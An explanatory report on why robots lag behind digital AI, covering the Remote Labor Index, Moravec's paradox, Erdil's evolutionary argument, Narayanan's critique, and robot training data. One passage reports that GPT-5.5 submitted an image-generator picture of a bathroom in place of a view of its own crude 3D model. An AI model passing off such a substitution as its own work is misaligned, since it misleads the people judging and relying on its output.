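# Why robots may lag behind digital AI, and what the delay means for workers and politics

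## What does it mean to say that robots lag behind digital AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems do a growing share of the work that people do at a computer, such as writing software, drafting reports and analysing data. Robots do a much narrower range of manual work. Robot arms have welded car bodies for decades and wheeled robots carry goods around warehouses, but few robots can handle a variety of objects in a place that nobody has arranged for them. People who say that robots lag behind digital AI mean this gap, and they usually expect it to last for years.

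Distinguishing digital tasks from embodied tasks makes it easier to test the claim that robots lag behind digital AI. In a digital task, such as translating a letter or reconciling a bank account, the inputs and outputs are information, so a person or a program can do it entirely through a computer. An embodied task, such as changing a bandage or hanging a door, needs a human or robotic body to act on the physical world.

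*The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (Stanford University, 2026) defines a robot as an engineered physical thing that can sense itself or its surroundings and produce physical effects on them. A robot doesn't need AI to meet this definition, and early robot vacuum cleaners had none. Most factory robots follow a script. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey for the research group Epoch AI, describes an arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. The lag is between digital AI, such as ChatGPT, and robots that perceive, decide and act without a person in control, so a country can have many robots and still have a large lag.

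### Most jobs mix digital and embodied tasks

An accountant spends most of the week on digital tasks such as posting entries, preparing tax returns and tracing errors, but one who audits a company may also have to visit its warehouse and count the stock. A nurse does digital tasks, such as checking drug charts and writing handover notes, and embodied ones, such as turning patients, finding veins and cleaning wounds. An electrician draws up quotes, reads plans and orders parts on a screen, then crawls through a loft to pull a cable.

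If an AI system could do every digital task in these three jobs, it would take over nearly all of the accountant's work, a good part of the nurse's, and a smaller part of the electrician's, such as paperwork. None of the three jobs would disappear entirely. The claim that robots lag behind digital AI is therefore about tasks, and we need further steps to draw conclusions about jobs.

"Embodied" work includes more than what people usually call manual work, and some of it is highly skilled. Surgery is embodied, and few people train for longer than surgeons do. Surgical robots work by teleoperation, meaning that the surgeon decides where to cut and controls the robot directly, so the use of these robots does not show that surgery has been automated.

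Classroom teaching is harder to classify. A teacher does little with tools, and a program on a tablet can explain fractions. But a teacher also notices which child has stopped listening, breaks up fights and keeps a room of thirty people working. Software can supply the explanation but not an adult in charge of the room, so whether teaching is a digital or an embodied task depends on which of these parents and schools think they are paying for.

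Plenty of poorly paid work, such as data entry, is wholly digital. A long lag would therefore protect both surgeons and cleaners for a time, while tax lawyers and data-entry clerks would face automation first.

### Capability lag and deployment lag

The word "lag" covers two delays. Capability lag is the delay before robots can do a task at all. Deployment lag is the further delay before they do it reliably, cheaply and in large numbers. Both are longest in manipulation, which means grasping, moving and using objects, rather than in walking or driving. Robots that only have to navigate already deliver food in several cities.

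Rivière and Denain rated tasks on a five-step scale of how far robots have progressed. At the first step, early research, robots have managed only fragments of the task. At the second, they do the task in the laboratory with severe limits, and at the third, they do it there with reasonable reliability. The fourth step is pilot deployment, and the fifth is production, where the robots' work justifies their cost. Capability lag is the delay in reaching the third step, and deployment lag is the delay from there to the fifth.

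In February 2026, Rivière and Denain ranked assembling IKEA furniture as the task robots were furthest from doing in practice. In the closest demonstration, a robot in Berkeley held planks in place while a human did all the screwing. Sorting packages on a conveyor belt ranked in the middle. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, had filmed one doing this for an hour with about 95% accuracy, at roughly a quarter of an average worker's speed, but Rivière and Denain knew of no real warehouse that used it. Picking up goods of varying weight and fragility had reached production. Stretch, a machine from Boston Dynamics, unloads cardboard boxes in working warehouses, and roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such systems succeed more than 99% of the time.

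Different things shorten the two delays, and shortening the capability lag is mostly up to researchers. Much of their effort goes into vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. They also try to narrow the sim-to-real gap, the drop in performance when a robot trained in simulation acts in the real world.

Deployment lag depends on price, repairs, safety and how fast factories can build robots. Figure's factory had reached a rate of one humanoid an hour, according to eWeek's *Figure’s Humanoid Robot Factory Just Hit a Major Production Milestone*. Running day and night at that rate, it would build 8,760 robots a year, while American manufacturing alone employs thirteen million people. The comparison gives only a sense of scale, because other firms build robots too and Figure had multiplied its output 24-fold in under four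 months. Digital AI also takes time to deploy, since firms have to learn how to use it and check its work, but it doesn't need a new body for each copy.

Two forecasters can seem to disagree about robots when their predictions are compatible. One expects robots to fold laundry well within two years, and the other expects hotel laundries to employ as many people in ten years as they do now. Both could be right, because employers may take years to adopt robots that can do the work. The date of adoption matters more for wages and votes than the date robots become capable.

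### How far digital AI has come, in one measurement

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) provides a fairly direct measure for digital work. It uses 240 projects that human professionals had already completed, most of them through freelance platforms. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, video, game development and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The index excludes projects that required physical labour, even local photography, or dealing with other people during the work.

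An AI agent, a program that works through a job in many steps and uses other software, receives the brief and files that the professional supplied and produces its own version. Human judges compare its version with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would have accepted it as the commissioned job. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

The best agent scored 2.5% on the index in October 2025. By the summer of 2026 the best score was 15.8%, which the index's makers published in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026 the best score was Claude Fable 5.2's 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

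Some of that rise comes from better testing. The first agents had one hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software (Brand and Burnham 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*). By the summer they had up to 24 hours, more than thirty professional programs and a second agent to criticise their drafts. The models also matter a great deal. After an early round of improvements to the test, Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4%. Under the summer's conditions, Claude Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Claude Opus 4.8, though it also had a larger budget to cover its higher price.

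The pass rate also depends on whether people or software judge the work. When the Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge, it passed 17.9% of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human judges passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator instead of a view of its own crude 3D model. A judge had to open the model to catch the substitution.

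The 41.3% score is not the share of office work that AI can do. Brand and Burnham find that the index leans towards multimedia projects because judges had to be able to assess the results by eye or ear. Each project also comes with everything the agent needs, while an office worker has to find out what the boss wants, which file is current and who must approve the result. Brand and Burnham expect that even if AI scored nearly perfectly, people would shift towards delegating and checking work, and whole professions would not disappear. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

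Digital work also varies in how easy it is for AI. On the index, projects that took people longer were no harder for the agents. The agents finished coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but they often failed to transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled musician can do quickly.

*Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports a September 2026 result in which Figure's humanoids completed 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes. This is higher than digital AI's 41.3% on the index, but it doesn't show that robots are ahead, because the tasks and the standards for success differ. Figure's trials covered three chores: tidying a living room, folding towels and making a bed. The index covers hundreds of projects that differ from one another in almost every respect. A home trial counted as a success if the robot finished the chore, whereas a freelance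 project counts only if the result is comparable to a professional's.

A fair comparison would need the same kind of test for physical work, using a few hundred paid jobs that plumbers, cooks and carers had done, with customers as the judges. Without such a test, the better evidence for a lag is that robots do few physical tasks outside the laboratory. Rivière and Denain examined five industrial tasks, of which one had reached production.

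### The economic vocabulary

A few ideas from economics help explain whether the lag changes anyone's pay or politics. One is exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that a technology could do or speed up. If a bookkeeper's job consists of ten equal tasks and software can help with six, the exposure is 60%. Exposure doesn't measure job losses, because the employer might cut staff or might keep everyone and take on more clients.

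Studies of exposure gave an early hint that AI would affect different people from those threatened by robots and older software. Brookings' *Automation and AI sound similar, but may have vastly different impacts* compares two such studies, which researchers at the American think tank published from 2019 onwards. The workers exposed to automation in general were mostly in routine, lower-paid jobs, in places like Toledo, Ohio, while those exposed to AI were better paid and better educated, and San Jose, in Silicon Valley, was the most exposed city. The AI study is a forecast based on the wording of patents, and it predates the current generation of systems.

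The effect on exposed workers depends on whether the machine complements them or substitutes for them. A machine complements workers if it makes their labour more valuable, and substitutes for them if it can replace their labour. A robot that lifts patients could complement care workers by leaving them more time for the rest of the job, which is roughly the role the Stanford review expects humanoids to play in care. A robot that unloads a lorry substitutes for the person who used to unload it.

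The elasticity of substitution measures how readily firms replace human hours with machine hours when their relative price changes. Suppose machine hours become 10% cheaper relative to human hours. If firms respond by using 20% more machine hours for each human hour, the elasticity is about 2, and spending on machines rises relative to spending on wages because 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. If they use only 5% more, the elasticity is about 0.5, and relative spending on machines falls because 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945. The inputs are substitutes when the elasticity is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. When they are complements, the input that stays scarce receives a growing share of spending as the other gets cheaper.

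In the extreme case, the scarce input becomes a bottleneck that limits total output no matter how much a firm adds of the other inputs. Software might design a thousand houses in an afternoon, but the number built would still depend on bricklayers. When economic models divide the economy into an intelligence sector and a physical sector, their results depend largely on how strong this effect is.

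The labour share is the fraction of national income that workers receive. Suppose a bakery adds £100,000 of value to its flour in a year and pays £60,000 in wages, so labour's share is 60%. The owner then buys a better oven, and value added rises to £150,000 and the wage bill to £75,000. The bakers as a group earn a quarter more, but their share has fallen to 50%. Across a country, too, pay can rise while the incomes of machine owners rise faster, and voters may care about either change.

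That last point belongs to political economy, the study of how economic interests shape politics and policy, and vice versa. It introduces the second of two claims that people often treat as one.

One claim is that robots will trail digital AI on physical tasks for long enough to matter, not just this year. This could turn out to be wrong quite soon if training data improves or hardware gets cheaper. The other claim is that the order of automation matters politically. On this view, a country where software takes over accountants' work ten years before robots take over cleaners' work will have different quarrels, alliances and laws from a country where the robots come first, or where everything comes at once. This claim could fail even if the lag is long, for instance if people who lose work to machines react in much the same way whatever their job was.

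## Is there a general reason why physical skills are harder for machines?

Many AI researchers believe that physical skills are inherently hard for machines, which, if true, would strengthen the claim that robots will trail digital AI for years. They cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers are good at things people find hard, such as chess and algebra, and bad at things people find easy, such as crossing a room or picking up a cup.

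Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the best-known statement of the idea that physical skills are harder for machines in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He wrote that computers could reach adult level on intelligence tests or at draughts comparatively easily, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement.

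Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, describes how researchers found that physical skills are harder for machines than reasoning. By 1965 they had programs that proved theorems and solved calculus problems about as well as first-year college students. In the early 1970s, groups at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers. The best of these robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed. By 1991 Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but roboticists could build only a complicated and unreliable machine to move the pieces.

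Moravec attributed the difference to evolution. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors had to see and move well to survive, so large parts of the brain do these things very efficiently. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and we are bad at it. We overlook both facts because nearly everyone can see and walk, and until computers arrived nobody reasoned better than we did. Moravec's example was pi. William Shanks spent years in the nineteenth century calculating 707 digits by hand, but only the first 527 were correct. In 1989 a computer calculated more than a billion.

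### Erdil's argument from the size of the genome

In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil (2024) accepts part of this explanation but argues that a skill's age can't fully explain how hard it is to automate. Basic communication is also very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil's own explanation, which he calls speculative, starts from how much information a brain holds.

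The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons. Recording the strength of each in one byte would take 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, so it takes two bits, for a total of about 750 megabytes. (Erdil gives 400 megabytes, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) The genome is therefore more than 100,000 times too small to record the strength of every connection. It can specify only a general layout, some rules for learning and a few instincts, and each person has to learn the rest after birth.

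Evolution shaped the learner, but the training takes place within one lifetime, so we shouldn't think of evolution as a billion-year training run that AI companies would have to repeat. To estimate how much computation that training takes, Erdil counts each synapse firing as roughly one arithmetic operation. Each synapse fires 1 to 100 times a second on average, which gives 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second for the whole brain. A person lives about a billion seconds by age 30, so the total is 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations.

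AI developers can already match this. The largest training runs passed 10²⁴ operations in about 2023 (Erdil 2025, *What AI can currently do is not the story*). One Nvidia H100, an AI chip, does about as many operations a second as Erdil estimates the brain does. That is at least 100,000 times what Moravec thought the first general-purpose robot would need, so a lack of computing power no longer explains why robots are clumsy.

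Epoch AI attributes differences in performance between AI systems to computation, data and algorithms. Erdil reasons that current systems have as much computation as a brain and far more data, so the brain must have better algorithms for the tasks where AI still does worse. The brain's algorithms aren't better for every task, since a language model can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and answer difficult questions about them, which no person can do.

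Erdil expects the brain's best algorithms to serve skills that are old and that mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction. Age matters because natural selection is slow. Even antibiotic resistance can take hundreds of generations to spread through bacteria in a laboratory. Seeing, grasping and moving meet both conditions, but reasoning is too recent. Communication is old enough, but communicating well is of little use to an animal whose companions communicate badly, so there was little pressure to improve it until human culture began to develop rapidly.

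The argument has two weak points. First, as Erdil concedes, extra time helps only if better designs remained to be found. If evolution reached the best possible design for grasping early on, another hundred million years would have added nothing. Second, the argument rules out a lack of data as the explanation. AI systems have seen far more text than any person has, but robots are short of recordings of physical work, so manipulation could be held back by data, algorithms or both.

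### Which tasks should AI automate first?

Erdil draws a rule for forecasting from this account. People differ little in abilities that evolution has refined for a long time. One mathematician may well be ten times as productive as another, but nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as their neighbour's. By Erdil's account, muscle control is harder than chess. We tend to think the opposite because we call a task hard when the best people do it far better than the rest of us. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) makes the same point about chess. Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, is much better than other people, but playing far better than any human takes little computation.

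Erdil's rule is to compare the median person with the best people after the same amount of training. The wider the gap, the sooner we should expect AI to automate the task. Equal training matters because a concert pianist outplays a beginner largely through practice, so the gap between them isn't evidence about evolution. The rule is rough, and Erdil treats it as one signal among many. For example, footballers who have trained equally hard differ a great deal, yet few people would conclude from this that robots will master football early.

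In December 2024 he expected AI to automate four kinds of work relatively early:

- the abstract parts of mathematics and science
- software engineering
- art that needs no physical skill, such as novels, music and digital images
- parts of senior management, where he thought AI would make managers more productive without taking their posts

Erdil expected the jobs of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to take longer to automate because they require dexterity. Teachers and pharmacists also work in person, but he thought their jobs demanded little dexterity.

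Two years later, mathematics has advanced fastest. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and by the next day independent mathematicians had confirmed it with several checking programs. In September, OpenAI had solved another Millennium Prize problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations, and in October it released 706 significant results at once.

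Software also fits the forecast, since the agents coded quickly on the Remote Labor Index. Digital art fits less well, because the best agent still failed on more than half of that index's projects, many of them multimedia work. Transcribing music is a clearer exception. Most people can't do it at all, so Erdil's rule would seem to put it among the tasks automated early, but the agents had trouble with it.

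People still do the work in the trades that Erdil placed later. Newman (2026), in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, lists plumbing a bathroom and repairing an engine among the jobs that robots can't yet plan and carry out alone, and finds that physical AI is mostly confined to test facilities and demonstration videos. Surgeons still control operations in hospitals, although researchers have shown that a robot can complete a complex procedure on experimental tissue, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*. In 2026, humanoid robots performed two operations on pigs, which was a first, as ABC News reported that July in *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time*.

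The predicted order has held so far, but this was an easy test to pass, because in December 2024 chatbots already wrote fluent English and robots were already far behind. A simpler theory, that AI learns fastest where it has the most data, predicts the same order, since the web is full of text and code. We can't tell from the record since 2024 whether evolution or data is the cause.

Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, applies Erdil's theory to the American labour market. Schaal had three AI models score about 19,000 work tasks on four criteria: how much people's performance varies, how much training data exists, how far the task depends on know-how that people can't put into words, and how large the brain's algorithmic advantage is. Management, science and technical occupations scored as the most exposed, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as the least.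 Online merchants and graphic designers were near the top of the list, with riggers and power-line installers at the bottom. Better-paid jobs tended to be more exposed.

These scores don't test the theory, because the models applied the theory's own criteria. Schaal also acknowledges that the examples in the instructions may have steered the models. For instance, the instructions gave debugging software as a task with abundant data.

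### Narayanan's objection

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology, that the paradox is neither true nor useful.

His first complaint is that nobody has tested it. A proper test would take a fair sample of tasks, measure how hard each one is for people and for AI, and plot one against the other. Researchers instead argue from the tasks that interest them. They ignore the many tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as playing noughts and crosses or judging how bright a picture is, and the many that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or hit songs.

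Suppose human and machine difficulty are unrelated, so that out of 100 tasks, 25 are easy for both people and machines, 25 are hard for both, 25 are hard only for machines and 25 are hard only for people. Anyone who drops the first 50 as uninteresting will find that all the rest fit the paradox. Narayanan concludes that the paradox describes what AI researchers find worth working on, and that it can't predict which problems will turn out to be easy.

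Some readers of AI as Normal Technology replied that Moravec's paradox was never meant to cover every task. One described it as a contrast between physical reality and tidy abstractions, saying that 32 bytes can record the position of the pieces on a chessboard but no practical amount of data fully describes a flower. This defence preserves the claim that perceiving and moving are harder for machines than formal reasoning, but it gives up the popular version, in which anything people find hard will be easy for AI. Narayanan's point about sampling weakens Erdil's argument less, because Erdil starts from the premise that human and machine difficulty are only weakly related.

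Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary story. Moravec had in mind programs such as STRIPS, which worked out how to stack blocks in the 1970s. Such programs reason well in closed domains like chess, where the rules are complete. They fail in open-ended settings because reasoning there depends on common sense, which believers in the paradox themselves consider hard for machines. Narayanan suspects that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a system could learn without the older abilities underneath it. He wrote that AI reasoning able to replace human experts in open-ended fields, such as law or scientific research, was "still very much unsolved".

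As of 2026, this claim no longer holds for mathematics. Research mathematics is open-ended in the relevant sense, since nobody can list in advance the ideas a proof will need, and AI now produces major results in it. Claude has no body, which also counts against the idea that abstract reasoning needs a foundation of physical skill, although Claude learned from text written by people who have bodies.

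Another part of Narayanan's argument has held up better. He suggests that AI improves fastest where something can check its answers immediately and accurately, and that legal arguments lack such a check. A computer can check a proof in Lean, but not a contract negotiation or a hiring decision, so success in mathematics may not carry over to most office work. Williams suggests that models able to solve the hardest mathematical problems may still struggle to plan a wedding.

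### False comfort about robots

Narayanan thinks the paradox misleads people about both digital AI and robots. It encourages technology leaders to expect superhuman AI scientists and chief executives soon, and encourages some of them to favour spending on AI science at the expense of human scientists. It also encourages people in general to assume that robots are a distant concern.

His evidence for the second danger is computer vision, which people used to cite as an example of the paradox. Sight is among the oldest and most vital skills that animals have, yet AI became dramatically better at tasks such as recognising objects around 2012 and 2013, once researchers began to run neural networks on graphics chips. Most of the scientific ideas predated Moravec's book, but researchers had lacked the right hardware.

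Newman notes that some vision problems in robotics are still unsolved after the breakthrough, including picking an object out of a crowded scene, seeing where to grasp it and judging where a foot can safely go. But the breakthrough shows that an old skill can go from hopeless to useful within a few years, and manipulation could do the same.

There are already signs of this. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of 15 household challenges for robots, such as spreading peanut butter and opening a door with a key. He told *Scientific American* ("He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it") that he had expected the hardest to take a year or 18 months. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, completed 11 of the 15 within about three months. Holson had thought home robots were at least 15 years away, and now says they are at least six years away.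 He also warned that the same robot might fail if the table, lighting or sock were different. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports an average success rate of 52%.

### What the paradox can and cannot predict

Moravec's paradox is most useful for predicting the rough order in which AI will learn skills, especially for work it can't yet do at all. In an influential 2023 study of which jobs language models would affect, Eloundou and colleagues treated a need for scientific skills as a sign that a task would be hard to automate. In March 2025 Erdil argued the opposite, reasoning that evolution had not given people efficient algorithms for science. AI's results in mathematics in 2026 support his argument.

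Moravec's idea that reasoning is easier for machines than physical skills has been a poor guide to dates, and his own forecast is the clearest example. In 1991 he expected general-purpose robots that could clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients to arrive between 2000 and 2010, two decades before reasoning programs went well beyond human ability in the early 2030s. By 2026 AI was solving famous mathematical problems, while cooking a meal was still on Newman's list of things robots had yet to master.

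Erdil's version of the evolutionary argument is also hard to turn into dates. In the March 2025 essay he tried to estimate when researchers would find algorithms as good as the brain's. He assumed the search would take somewhere between the computation the field had already used (10²⁶ to 10³⁰ operations) and a physical limit on what evolution could have used (10⁴⁵). He treated each power of ten in that range as equally likely. If the field's total grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of those 15 to 19 powers of ten, which gives about a 20% chance of finding the algorithms by then. He halved this because the model might be wrong, then added that the true figure should be well above 10%, because machines can make up for worse algorithms with more computation. Algorithms that good would work for plumbing as well as mathematics, so even someone who accepts the evolutionary argument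 can't rule out a short lag.

Physical Intelligence attributes the paradox to scarce data, and one of its experiments supports this. Its robot model, already trained on a wide variety of physical tasks, needed less than nine hours of additional recordings for most of the new challenges. A standard model for images and text, with the same additional training but no earlier robot training, failed at every challenge. If scarce data is the main obstacle, the length of the lag depends more on how quickly robot makers can collect recordings of physical work than on how long our ancestors have been using their hands.

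## Why do robots learn to handle objects more slowly than language models learn to write?

Language models learned to write from text that people had already put online, and text is also what they have to produce. People have uploaded many videos of cooking and cleaning, but hardly any include the motor commands a robot would need to do the same. Robot makers therefore have to create most of their training data themselves.

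### From a camera image to a movement

A vision-language-action model joins two networks. A vision-language model, the kind used in chatbots that can discuss a photograph, turns the camera images and the instruction into lists of numbers. An action head, which is usually much smaller, combines those numbers with the robot's current position and outputs a short sequence of movements. In *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a very large one by attaching an action head to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has 552 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). In one of their simulated tests, the head planned 16 small movements at a time, and the robot carried out eight before it looked again.

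The action head learns by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task many times while the robot records its camera images and movements. The training program blends a recorded sequence of movements, A, with random noise, ε, to get (1 − τ)ε + τA, where τ ranges from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recorded movement). The head learns to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise to the movement, and training reduces the squared error of its predictions. On the robot, the head starts from new random noise and turns it into a movement by following its own predictions in four steps.

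Starting from noise lets the head produce one of several good movements. If half the demonstrators passed a vase on the left and half on the right, a model that predicted their average would steer into the vase. But the head learns only to move as people moved in similar-looking scenes, and nothing in this training checks whether the plug went into the socket or the towel got folded.

Robots also have to act in time. A chatbot can take a minute to answer, but a glass can slip from a robot's hand in a fraction of a second. Yu and colleagues' model took a median of 216 milliseconds to produce each sequence on four high-end AI chips, compared with 115 for a model with 2 billion parameters on one chip. Figure's *Helix* divides the work between a slow network that interprets the scene and the instruction and a fast one that updates the movements 200 times a second.

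A strong general-purpose model can also control a robot directly, without an action head. The Chinese robotics company Galbot, whose staff also worked on *ScaleVLA*, tried this with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) found that Astra could correct a robot that was heading for the wrong target, but struggled to coordinate the fingers of a robotic hand. It did better when paired with π0.5, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence, and the pair completed 48% of a set of gripper tasks. When Astra worked alone on 50 trials, it used 1.13 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, or about 23 million for each attempt at one small task. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) summarises another test with a similar result, in which Astra handled meaning well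 but had limited precise control.

### How small errors grow

Suppose a robot's hand drifts five millimetres to the left as it reaches for a mug. The person who recorded the demonstrations always approached straight on, so the model has no example of a grasp from this position. Its next movement is slightly less accurate, which takes the hand somewhere even less familiar. Roboticists call this compounding error. If a task takes 100 movements and each has a 1% chance of an error, a robot that can't recover from errors finishes only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). A robot that recovers from nine in ten errors finishes 90% of the time.

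Language models also learn by imitation, and they choose each word based on the words they have already written, so their errors can build up too. But the web is so varied that even an odd sentence resembles something in the training data. A writer can also delete a bad sentence, but a robot that drops a glass can't undo the mistake.

In Yu and colleagues' test on a real robot, performance fell when objects were in unfamiliar positions. The two-armed robot had to pick up a phone charger with one hand, pass it to the other and plug it into a power strip. Most of the demonstrations began with the charger near the same spot. When the charger started there in a trial, the largest model succeeded 9 times out of 10. When the researchers turned or moved the charger, or moved the power strip, it succeeded 8 times out of 15. The 2-billion-parameter model managed 4 out of 10 and 5 out of 15. Every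 failure from the familiar spot happened while the robot was inserting the plug, the step where a small error matters most.

There were few trials, but simulated tests gave similar results. The largest model completed 96% of a standard set of tabletop tasks, but 45% when the researchers changed the objects or surroundings in some of them.

Demonstrations that include recovery from a failure help robots learn. *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics* reports that Figure discarded slow or failed recordings when training a parcel-handling robot, but kept those that included a correction if it blamed the failure on chance in the environment rather than operator error.

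More demonstrations help as well, but less and less as the task gets more precise. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained more than 100 models in simulation on tasks such as pushing a square peg into a square hole. They varied the clearance between peg and hole, P, and found that the number of demonstrations N needed for a given success rate follows

log N = m/(P − c) + n,

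where m and n are constants and c is the finest clearance the system can ever manage. For the peg, c was 2.35 millimetres. As P approaches c, the fraction grows without limit. The fitted formula implies roughly 400 demonstrations for a 50% success rate at a clearance of 10 millimetres, and roughly 7,000 at 4 millimetres. Doubling the data cut the failure rate by about 39% at the wider clearance and by only 12% at the narrower one.

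The limit c is a property of the whole system, not of the task. Adding a camera to the robot's wrist or using better demonstrations lowered c. Engineers who program a robot from an exact model of its surroundings can also reach high precision without demonstrations. Xu and colleagues measured how many demonstrations a robot needs to learn precision by imitation, using one learning method that started from scratch on each task.

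Large pretrained models seem to need fewer demonstrations. On one set of simulated tasks, Yu and colleagues' 552-billion-parameter model reached 87.8% success from 10 demonstrations per task, slightly better than the 2-billion-parameter model did from 50. What a network learns from text and images evidently carries over to movement, which is one of the better reasons to expect a short lag.

### Why robots can't practise as cheaply as software

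Practice is another way to get beyond the demonstrations. Developers have a model write thousands of programs, and they run each one against automatic tests and reward the attempts that pass. The computer can run many attempts at once and clean up after a failure by deleting some files.

A robot learning to plug in a phone charger needs a real charger to practise with. After each attempt, a person or another machine has to pull out the plug and put everything back where it started. If the plug bends, the next attempt is a slightly different task. Someone also has to decide whether the attempt succeeded, which is easy with a plug but harder with a nearly made bed.

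A physical robot also cannot run faster than real time. Successful attempts in Yu and colleagues' charger test took around two minutes, so 10,000 attempts would take one robot about two weeks of nonstop work, not counting the time to reset the scene. Extra robots would shorten this, but each one costs money and needs its own charger, table and attendant.

The difficulty of running trials on real robots also slows research, because engineers can't easily tell which of two models is better. Xu and colleagues ran tens of thousands of trials, which was practical only because a simulator resets itself. Yu and colleagues ran 75 on the real robot. From the familiar spot, π0.5 succeeded 8 times out of 10 and the largest model 9 times, a difference that could easily be luck. Telling a robot that works 99% of the time from one that works 99.9% of the time takes far more trials, since in 1,000 attempts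 the first would fail about ten times and the second about once.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Because practice is so slow, robots depend heavily on recorded data. In the *Science Robotics* editorial *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025), Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. By comparison, the largest set of teleoperated robot recordings reported at the time held about one year of data.

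Someone who read 250 words a minute without ever sleeping would get through about 130 million words a year, or 13 trillion in 100,000 years, which is about the scale of the text that trains large language models. In an interview with UC Berkeley News that appeared in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg said the calculation covered only text and that robots would probably need more data than language models.

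The calculation compares two quantities of data, so it predicts when the gap will close only if the rate of collection stays the same, which it hasn't. IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics* reports that Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, collected more than 100,000 hours of robot data within a year. That is about 11 years of recording, and at that rate the gap would take about 9,000 years to close.

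*How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, an essay on Substack, looks for a practical way to collect as much robot data as the 2 trillion tokens of text used to train Llama 2, a language model from 2023. It assumes that a robot records ten useful tokens a second, so one robot working without a break would need about 6,300 years. Allowing for idle time and useless footage raises this to 70,000 years, which a fleet of 1,000 robots would cut to 70. The essay then divides by ten for the data that simulation could supply, and by ten again for the data that video of people could supply, and ends at 0.7 years and a cost of about a billion dollars.

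The last step overstates how much data simulation and video add. Ten years of simulation and ten years of video for each year of robot data make 21 years, not 100, so the fleet would need about 3.3 years. The essay does allow for a few years, and it acknowledges a larger risk. If the hard part is the contact between gripper and object, simulation and video may not be able to replace robot data at all.

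### Four places to get robot data

Teleoperation gives the best recordings, because the robot stores the exact position of every joint alongside the video. It is also slow, since eight hours of work produce eight hours of data, as Goldberg told UC Berkeley News. Companies in China and the United States already pay people to teleoperate robots in warehouses, but the work is tedious, and robots learn little from one warehouse's recordings that they can use elsewhere.

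Simulation can produce data as fast as computers can run it, and it works well for walking, flying and backflips. Figure used simulation, along with more than 1,000 hours of recorded human motion, to train the network that keeps its humanoids balanced. That network replaced 109,504 lines of handwritten code, according to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*.

Simulation is much less reliable for manipulation. When a hand grips a glass, the outcome depends on tiny changes in where the surfaces touch, how far the fingertips give and the amount of friction, which depends on texture too fine to see. Engineers struggle to measure these things, let alone model them. Goldberg points out that an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it. A grasp can therefore look right in simulation and still fail on a real robot, and this sim-to-real gap is most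 troublesome in manipulation. Cloth is even harder to handle, because a towel has no fixed shape and no single correct place to hold it. Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* notes that a slight slip of one finger can make the material bunch up or fall.

Video of people is the most plentiful source of training data. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people cooking, stacking and folding. But flat images don't give exact positions in three dimensions or show how hard a hand is pressing. A person's hand also differs from a robot's.

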